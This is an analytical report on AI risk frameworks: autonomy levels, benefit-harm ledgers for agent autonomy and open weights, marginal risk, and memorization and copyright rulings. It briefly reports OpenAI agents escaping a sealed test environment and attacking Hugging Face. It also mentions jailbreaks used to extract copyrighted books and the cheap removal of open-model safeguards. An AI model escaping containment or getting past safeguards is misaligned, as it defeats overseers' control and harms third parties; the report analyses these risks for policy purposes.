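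A higher level is not necessarily worse. Level 5 might suit an agent that sorts holiday photographs, although some researchers argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. The levels also distinguish arrangements that AIVSS rates the same. AIVSS gives an autonomy rating of 0 whenever a human is always involved, whether the human plans the work or only approves the agent's actions.

But the levels don't measure severity. An observer might be watching an agent that sorts photographs or one that runs a power station, so a company would still need to assess the possible damage. The levels also don't include a rule for choosing the right one for a task.

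### How much autonomy people grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how much autonomy users choose. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to watching for problems.

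The levels describe this change well, as a move towards the observer's role. They work less well as a permanent label for a product, because the same agent can have a different level for each user or session. An AIVSS score assigned at release may also soon be wrong, because a user who turns off approvals could change the autonomy rating from 0 to 1 without any change to the software. The autonomy rating also doesn't distinguish a user who watches closely from one who is away, though an assessor might count close supervision as a mitigation.

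The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The increase was fairly steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy depends on both capability and people's decisions to use it.

Anthropic also studied actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic's own model inferred them from limited records, and they predate the more capable agents released later in 2026.

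If the 0.8% figure is roughly right, a human could check every irreversible action by reviewing about 8 of every 1,000 actions an agent takes. This favors OWASP's advice on excessive agency over approval for every action, because following that advice would preserve nearly all the time saved. Some reversible actions can still do serious damage before anyone notices, so the number of approvals should probably be somewhat higher. In the database example, an agent that asked only before critical actions would have an autonomy rating of 0.5 and a score of 7.7, compared with 7.6 if it asked every time.

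The usage figures can't show how much autonomy is excessive. Experienced users may turn off approvals because they have learned which tasks are safe, or because they are tired of clicking. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without approvals and compare how often things go wrong and how much work gets done.

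## Two benefit and harm ledgers: agent autonomy and open model weights

A benefit and harm ledger includes the benefits that a severity score leaves out, but someone then has to weigh them against the harms. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits and risks of agent autonomy and concludes that nobody should build the most autonomous kind of agent. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed the benefits and risks of open model weights, which anyone can download, in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It recommended monitoring open weights without restricting their release.

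### Agent autonomy, value by value

Mitchell and her three co-authors worked at Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. They grade an agent by how much of a program's behavior the model controls.

1. Simple processor: the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. Router: the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. Tool call: the model picks a tool and the inputs to give it.
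4. Multi-step agent: the model decides what to do next and when to stop, using functions that people wrote.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

They then collected statements about agents from product pages, surveys, case studies, news articles and research, and grouped them under 14 values. For each value they describe the benefits and risks they found and judge what happens as autonomy increases. Three of the entries, reworded, are:

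| Value | Benefit | Risk | Effect of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | An agent sorts someone's documents, which leaves them more time for their family | Finding and fixing a chain of the agent's mistakes is slow and stressful | Mixed: accurate agents save more time and inaccurate ones waste more |
| Privacy | Tasks can stay confidential from everyone except the agent's provider | The agent needs access to calendars, contacts and messages, and could expose other people's secrets | More risk |
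| Safety | Robots defuse bombs or work in factories that are hazardous for people | Steps that seem safe separately do harm in combination, or the agent gets around a guardrail | More risk |

In the main text, Mitchell and colleagues give five values a mixed verdict: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. They record only an increase in risk for the other nine. Some of these nine verdicts leave out benefits. Flexibility, for example, increases with autonomy and helps users do more, but its verdict mentions only the risk. The entries for trust and truthfulness list no benefits.

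### From the entries to a ban

Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and many foreseeable harms. But an appendix to their paper lists benefits at the highest level of autonomy, including "complete automation of complex processes". Justifying their proposed ban therefore requires weighing these benefits against the harms.

A more plausible reading is that full autonomy has no clear benefit over level 4. That reading fits many of the paper's examples. A developer could build a document sorter from functions written in advance, and a bomb-disposal robot can have a human operator. The reading fits programming less well, because a coding agent's purpose is to write and run new code.

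If full autonomy does add some benefit, the conclusion depends on weights. For each value *i*, let *b*ᵢ be the benefit added by moving from level 4 to level 5, *h*ᵢ the harm added, and *w*ᵢ the importance of that value. The harms outweigh the benefits only if

Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ > Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ

The paper gives the direction of most changes but not their size, and it doesn't state how much each value should count. Suppose full autonomy adds three units of efficiency and removes one unit of safety. If a unit of each counts equally, full autonomy does more good than harm. The result reverses only if a unit of safety is worth more than three units of efficiency.

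Mitchell and colleagues come closest to assigning a weight when they call safety risks "particularly concerning", because these affect human life and can lead to other harms. They rank safety highly but don't specify how much efficiency people should give up for it. Even giving safety absolute priority would not determine whether the benefits outweigh the harms, because the safety entry includes both lives saved and lives lost.

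A general ban also has to be justified across very different uses. The paper's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a strong argument for a human check on nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one for a human check on an agent whose mistakes someone can undo.

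It is also unclear which agents the ban would cover. The description of level 5 counts any agent that writes and runs code as fully autonomous, including ordinary coding agents. The paper's introduction is narrower and refers to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints". Under that wording, an agent in a sealed test environment would be acceptable as long as it stayed inside. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, so a developer who intends to build a constrained agent may not succeed. The incident strengthens the safety and security entries but doesn't show how large the benefits are.

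Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which might be fully autonomous, would help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. The ledger lists possible climate benefits under sustainability, but the paper does not estimate how large they might be.

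*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which cites Mitchell and colleagues, grades autonomy by the user's role. Even at the highest level, the user can stop the agent.

### NTIA's ledger for open weights

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the NTIA report, which came out in July 2024 after the agency received 332 public comments. The report covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

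Open weights are both beneficial and hazardous because the same features help honest and malicious users. Being able to retrain the model lets a hospital adapt it to its own work, but also lets a criminal remove its safeguards. Running it on their own computers keeps the hospital's data private and also hides the criminal's requests. The developer can't withdraw the model from either of them.

| Area | Benefits | Risks |
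|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Cyberdefense, safety research and outside audits | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Geopolitics | Other countries build on US models, which extends US influence | Rival countries use US models for military and intelligence work |
| Society | Research for the public good, creative tools and tests for bias | Sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent, disinformation and discrimination |
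| Competition and research | Small companies and universities can use advanced models cheaply | The market looks more competitive than it is, because a few companies still control the computing power |

NTIA counts a benefit or risk only if it is marginal, which means it must pass three tests. It must differ between open and closed models of this kind, be greater than that of other technologies and smaller AI models, and go beyond that of weights that are already public. The third test matters most for policies that would restrict release. Under the second, a company can't credit an open model with a benefit that a search engine already provides equally well.

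One of the best-documented harms, the use of open image generators to make sexual images of children, doesn't fit the second test well because these generators are far smaller than the models in the report. NTIA still counts this harm because open models increase it compared with both closed models and earlier tools.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

NTIA could not determine whether the marginal risks exceeded the marginal benefits, overall or within each area. For example, it could not say whether open weights helped attackers more than defenders, or how to weigh either effect against the harm from sexual images of children.

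It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. Restrictions might keep dangerous models from some malicious users, but they would slow safety research, might drive talent and investment abroad, and would not stop other countries from releasing models. They would also reduce the evidence available for a later decision. Monitoring would cost money but leave the other options open.

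Under the recommended system, the government would collect evidence on each risk and compare it with thresholds set in advance. It would consider restrictions or other measures once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. That wording favors release when the risks and benefits are close or unclear. The announcement (NTIA, 2024) also presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available.

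The weakness of this plan is that evidence of harm may appear only after a release, when nobody can recall the weights. NTIA acknowledged this and proposed watching closed models for early warning, since open models tend to reach similar abilities months or years later, a delay it called the "policymaking runway". But NTIA also said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks, so its recommendation relied on capacity the government still had to build.

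### Marginal risk in six steps

NTIA took its definition of marginal risk for society from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They propose six steps for assessing how an open model could be misused. The table shows how they apply the steps to automated searches for software flaws.

| Step | Assessment in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
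| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free |
| 3. Describe the existing defenses | Defenders run the same tools, use several layers of protection and pay people who report flaws |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users automating the search with an open model; closed models might not detect misuse reliably either |
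| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not greatly favor attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same six steps, they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image generators had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, and good defenses were hard to find. An overall judgment on open models would have hidden this difference. When they applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

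Others count openness as a safety benefit in itself. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that it allows independent scrutiny. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus that open-source security tools help defenders more than attackers. Part of CISA's reasoning is that attackers can often get the tools anyway, so releasing them openly adds less risk. The analogy between security tools and AI models is weaker when a model can carry out much of an attack by itself, because an ordinary tool still needs a skilled user.

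The framework improves only the assessment of harms. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and doesn't cover risks nobody has thought of.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection to marginal risk is that each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose there are 100 successful cyberattacks a year, and each new open model raises that number by 4%. A regulator that allows any release adding less than 5% would approve all of them. After 20 releases there would be about 219 attacks a year, more than double the original number.

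A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, for example, measures a model against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's test for new risks uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. But a fixed baseline can also overstate how much harm blocking a model would prevent. If 19 equally capable models are already online, blocking the twentieth prevents little harm and loses whatever benefit it would have added.

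The right baseline therefore depends on the decision. For a single release, regulators need to know what blocking it would change, so they should compare it with what is available now. For a policy on open models in general, they need to know the total effect of the releases the policy would allow. A limit on that total could stop a series of small increases from adding up to a large one.

NTIA's third test uses the current baseline, which makes sense for restrictions because they can't recall weights that are already released. NTIA also warns that releasing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. Its proposed thresholds could limit the total risk, but only if officials set them on the overall level of each risk and not on the increase from each model.

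### Which entries changed by late 2026

In 2025, US policy moved from monitoring open models towards promoting them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January. In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It cited their value to start-ups, researchers and organizations with sensitive data, and their geostrategic value.

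By 2026, Congress was more worried about who made the open models Americans were using. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, describes US companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released it on 20 November after examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

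| Entry | NTIA in 2024 | House chairs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Marginal risk unclear | A Chinese open model can build complete exploits without human help |
| Delay before open models catch up | Months or years | Chinese models no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity |
| Cheap models for businesses | A likely benefit | A benefit that companies are already getting |
| Influence from widely used models | An opportunity for the United States | A source of dependence on China |

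The cyber entry changed the most. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American AI developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. Users can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

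The chairs also cite public reports of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Step 4 of the 2024 assessment lacked this kind of evidence. To establish marginal risk, though, investigators would also have to show that the attacker could not have done as well with a closed model or older tools.

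The geopolitical entry changed because the leading open models are now Chinese. In 2024, NTIA hoped that foreign companies would adopt American models. Now American companies are adopting Chinese ones, and the chairs count this as a harm even though the companies save money. They compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. They expect models to be harder to remove than hardware because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, where it is difficult to trace. They say replacing such models can take months.

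The report combines two separate concerns, that the models are open and that they are Chinese. Smalley reports that its 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China. But if it had the same cyber capability, criminals could probably remove its safeguards just as cheaply, so it would not reduce misuse.

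Even these critics want cheap open models. In its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China asks whether US strategy spares companies from choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans want Trump to support low-cost American models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote US open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

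### Counting entries and weighing them

Neither ledger measures benefits and harms in a common unit. Mitchell and colleagues use arrows to show whether risk rises, and NTIA uses prose. Counting entries does not show that autonomy is bad, because the count depends on how the researchers divided the subject, as with MIT's repository. Mitchell and colleagues find that risk alone rises for nine of the 14 values. If they had combined privacy and security, which have similar benefits in the paper, the count would be eight of 13 for the same agents.

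The same problem affects a review that reports percentages. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, labeled the ideas in 88 studies with short codes and grouped them into types of benefit and risk.

| Benefits | Share of benefit codes | Risks | Share of risk codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 38% | Technical | 32% |
| Strategic | 35% | Organizational | 28% |
| Relational | 27% | Societal | 24% |
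| | | Regulatory | 16% |

The percentages on each side add up to 100%, so they don't show whether the benefits or the harms are larger. The shares within each side don't measure the size of each benefit or harm either. For example, regulatory risks, such as compliance failures, have two thirds as many codes as societal risks, which include job losses, greater inequality and the erosion of democracy. That ratio reflects what the codes cover, not how severe the risks are.

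Jafari and colleagues don't use the shares as weights, and they reject the idea of a single best trade-off between value and risk. One strategy they suggest is to maximize value while keeping risk below a ceiling. Like the acceptable-risk test in the EU's Code, this removes the need for a common unit, but someone still has to set the ceiling. Google DeepMind's exception for open weights does need a common unit, because it requires a judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks.

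### Gains for some people, harms to others

The people who benefit from agent autonomy and open model weights are often not the people who are harmed. An agent can save its user time but leak a friend's messages. One open model can give a start-up a cheap alternative to paid services, while a teenager uses another to make sexual images of a classmate. Simply adding up the benefits and harms would let the start-up's savings offset the harm to the classmate.

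Both ledgers mention particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs or women targeted with fake images, but neither totals the effects for each group. Such totals would at least show who bears the harm and whether anyone could protect or compensate them. NTIA also judges effects from a national point of view. It counts a Chinese company's savings from building on an American model as a risk, although the company would call them a benefit.

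### Uncertainty and irreversible harm

The two ledgers also lead to different recommendations when the evidence is unclear. Mitchell and colleagues treat foreseeable harm as enough reason not to build fully autonomous agents, while NTIA requires significant evidence of risk before it would restrict open weights. Had each used the other's standard, Mitchell and colleagues might have recommended monitoring agents, and NTIA might have recommended banning open weights.

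Whether people can undo a decision should affect which standard they use. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a model would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and would also do 110 units of harm a year.

| Decision | Total if safe (95%) | Total if dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
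| Test for a year, then publish only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Test for a year, learn nothing and publish | 90 | −900 | 40.5 |
| Keep the weights private, offer access online, and withdraw it after a year if dangerous | 100 | −100 | 90 |

Waiting is worth the lost year only if the tests reveal something. This supports NTIA's emphasis on evidence, but also shows the drawback of releasing a model before collecting that evidence. Online access does best here because the company can withdraw it, but the example assumes that users benefit as much as they would from open weights. If they got only half the benefit, the expected value of online access would fall to about 42, slightly less than that of publishing the weights immediately.

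By this reasoning, the case for caution before a decision is stronger for open weights than for most agents, because a company can usually shut down an agent that causes trouble but can't recall published weights. Yet the recommendations in the two ledgers are a ban for agents and monitoring for weights. This difference is easier to defend for agents that control weapons or can escape their developer's control, because shutting them down may come too late or be impossible.

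## Memorization: recall, privacy and copyright in separate frameworks

Memorization means that a model's weights store specific training data that someone may later recover. Standards bodies, privacy regulators and courts each deal with part of this property and use different tests.

### Measuring memorization

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorization from extraction, which is getting a model to output specific training data. Extraction is strong evidence of memorization, because a model can only get a long, distinctive passage from its weights. A failed extraction is weaker evidence that the passage wasn't memorized, because another prompt might still extract it.

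In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of an exact match:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given all the text before it. On average, someone would need 1/*p* prompts to get the passage once.

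| Typical probability per token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0014% | about 70,000 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 190 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if *p* is at least 0.1%. Even this small probability is meaningful because ordinary text has so many possible continuations that a model would almost never produce 50 particular tokens by chance. They checked this by testing Meta's Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. In one of these books, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

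A 0.1% threshold suitable as scientific evidence may be too low for law or policy, because few people would send 1,000 prompts to obtain 50 tokens of a novel. However, the researchers mention later work in which passages near that threshold often came out almost word for word on the first attempt.

### Why accuracy can require memorization

Feldman made the main theoretical case for memorization in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He studied classifiers, which assign labels to examples, and defined memorization differently. A learning algorithm memorizes an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to do so without that example in the training data. *SoK* (2023), a review of the research, calls this "self-influence". Suppose models trained with a photograph of a rare beetle in their data label it correctly 95% of the time, and models trained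 without it do so 10% of the time. The difference of 85 percentage points measures how much the algorithm memorized the label.

Feldman's argument starts from the long tail of many datasets, in which a few kinds of example are common and many others appear only once or twice. A single training photograph of a beetle doesn't indicate whether the species will appear again. If the correct label can't be predicted from general patterns, the learner has to memorize it or get it wrong. One such mistake barely affects accuracy, but a long tail produces many.

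In simplified form, the result is that a model's expected error is at least

best achievable error + *τ* × *m*

where *m* is the number of examples that appeared once in training and whose labels the model gets wrong, and *τ* is the expected share of future data that belongs to a kind seen exactly once. For example, suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs includes 2,000 species that appear once, and each of these species makes up one in 20,000 future photographs on average. A model that gets all 2,000 labels wrong has an error rate at least 2,000 ÷ 20,000, or 10 percentage points, above the best achievable.

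This result depends on the length of the tail. If every species appeared hundreds of times, *m* would be zero and the argument would give no reason to memorize anything. The result also assumes that knowledge of common species does not determine the labels of rare ones. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes a later information-theoretic proof that high accuracy requires memorizing one-off examples, but adds that it is unclear how closely these theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

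Within the theory, memorization can also reduce accuracy if the data contain many mislabeled examples. *SoK* explains that a learner can't statistically distinguish these from useful rare examples during training, so it will memorize some of them too.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. Removing the most memorized training examples reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, as the theory predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to combinations of rare features. For instance, a model that has memorized a rare dialect word and a rare verb form might understand a sentence that contains both, even if it has never seen them together.

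### Facts and wording

Feldman's result requires a classifier to remember the beetle's label, but not the photograph. Similarly, a language model may need to remember that mercury boils at about 357°C, but it doesn't need the textbook's wording. The theorem doesn't show that a model has to store text word for word, and it doesn't estimate what the model would lose without that text.

The theorem also concerns rare examples, whereas models often recite text they have seen many times. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. For one copyrighted book, they could extract only widely duplicated quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An argument about rare examples is a poor defense of reciting a bestseller, whose text may appear all over the internet.

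The benefit and the hazard are harder to separate for personal data. A medical case that appears once in the training data may be what enables a model to recognize a rare disease, but the rarity of the case may also make the patient identifiable.

Phi 4 shows that a company can build a working model without training it on whole copyrighted books, but not how much performance the company gave up, since Phi 4 also differs from Llama in size, training data and design. To measure how removing memorized text affects performance, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without, and compare them on tasks that don't involve reciting it.

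### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated without permission and that several developers used for training. They chose half the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, the researchers tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters from beginning to end. *The Great Gatsby* required about 27,000 tests. They then calculated how much of each book fell within at least one extractable passage.

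The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. Each percentage is the share of the book that a model would reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least the probability shown.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
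| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

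An average hides how much memorization varies between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from Books3. A company might cite that figure as proof that memorization is a rare fault. The figure is correct, but it doesn't show how much the model memorized of a particular book, such as one of Orwell's. The variation also makes it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a model may have memorized one member's book and almost nothing of another's.

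### Books in production models

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model's probabilities and run it without filters. Companies that host their own models can train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and block any that appears in the output. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether such safeguards prevented extraction from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

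| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered in the best run | Did it require a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The share includes only long stretches of nearly identical text. *Harry Potter* was an unusually favorable target, since most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books in the study recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the models by overall risk. All four companies have since released newer models.

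GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. This limited what users could get from the model but didn't show what its weights contained. The refusal resembles an affordance more than a capability. A company can strengthen it without retraining the model to forget anything, but it works only while the weights stay private.

### Memorization as a privacy risk

NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to its AI risk framework, discusses memorization under data privacy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) attributes the concern to the large volumes of data that training requires, which may include personal data. The profile covers memorized text that infringes copyright in a separate category for intellectual property. A company that followed the profile would therefore consider memorization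 under both categories, but not its usefulness. MIT's repository similarly includes memorization only when it leads to harm.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information, so it matters legally whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, concludes that such models are not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in their parameters and someone may be able to extract it (EDPB, 2024).

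Some models, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, clearly aren't anonymous. For models not designed to provide personal data, regulators have to decide case by case. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely both that someone could extract personal data from it directly and that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

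The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant", and the standard test for books would measure it poorly because an address is much shorter than the 50 tokens that test uses. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a ten-token address in about 35% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a 50-token passage. Exact matching would also miss an address written in a different format. The opinion covers this problem by noting that parameters may differ from the original data but "still retain the original information".

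Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts in it, so a model that states the facts in different words usually keeps the benefit of memorization and avoids the harm. Rewording doesn't protect privacy in the same way, because a person's address is personal data however it is phrased. A filter for long verbatim passages could therefore prevent much copying but leave most of the privacy problem unsolved.

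The Board acknowledges that AI brings many opportunities and benefits, but these don't affect whether a model is anonymous. They can count later, if a company claims a "legitimate interest" as its legal basis for using personal data and has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned.

### Do the weights contain copies?

Courts in Munich and London answered this question differently, a week apart. In Munich, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion.

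| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
| Works | Lyrics by nine German authors | Photographs |
| Question about the weights | Is memorization a "reproduction"? | Is the model an "infringing copy"? |
| Evidence from outputs | Simple queries returned large parts of the lyrics | Getty dropped its claim about outputs |
| Answer | Yes | No |

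The Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges considered it irrelevant that the model stores works as probability values and not as a plain copy. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes their observation that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%". Cooper and colleagues use essentially the same evidence.

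OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception in German and EU law, which lets people copy works in order to analyze them. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court accepted that this exception covers copies made while preparing training data. It did not accept that the exception covers training the model itself, because a lasting copy in the weights serves no analytical purpose.

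In the London case, the High Court (2025) ruled on a narrower claim than those Getty had started with. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty dropped its claim about training for lack of a connection to the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The remaining question was whether Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by distributing the model there. The judge, Joanna Smith, decided that it had not. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

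The two judgments conflict less than they appear to, and both could be right about the works each court considered. The judges applied different laws to different kinds of model, and only the Munich judges had outputs showing that the disputed works were in the weights.

Both would be wrong as general accounts of how models work. A model that learns patterns can also store copies, because a pattern specific enough to generate all of *1984* is for practical purposes a copy of it. Although GEMA's queries succeeded, a model doesn't necessarily contain every work in its training data, as *Sandman Slim* shows. The evidence favors deciding separately for each work and model whether the model contains a copy.

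If only outputs can infringe, a company can comply by blocking them, without changing what the model has learned. That isn't enough if the weights are themselves a copy. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, such as bootleg DVDs, and could do the same with models. Destroying a model over a few songs would also end all its lawful uses, so a judge would have good reason to consider a narrower remedy first.

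### Appeals and rulings in 2026

On 31 July 2026, the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the AI music company Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports four kinds of infringement: copying for training in the United States, memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the songs it produced. The court also applied American law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defense, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. It found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

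The judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file. Both formats discard some of the original information, but an MP3 still contains a copy of the song. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that weights are only numbers, but it works less well for partly memorized works. An MP3 plays the same song every time, whereas a model might reproduce half a song once in 100 attempts. Neither Munich ruling sets a probability above which the weights count as a copy.

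*Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. The amount has not been decided. On the day of the ruling, *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the judgment was not yet final and that OpenAI's appeal in the earlier case was still pending.

Getty is also appealing. In December 2025, Smith gave it permission in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was a "novel and important" point that no court had considered. By then, Stability had retired all the relevant versions of its model. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in 2026.

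The EU's highest court may give some guidance in case C-250/25, which concerns Google's Gemini chatbot and news articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses. The court doesn't have to follow the advice, and liability for responses would not settle whether a model's weights are copies.

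In the United States, the first two court decisions on training found that it can be fair use, with limitations. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued had not presented convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Later plaintiffs might obtain such evidence using the methods from the extraction studies, if a model has memorized their work.

### Why the company frameworks set no threshold

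Cooper and colleagues describe verbatim extraction as a standard metric in reports on new models, so developers already measure memorization. But neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for memorization. The simplest explanation is that a leaked address or a recited novel is far less severe than the harms these frameworks cover.

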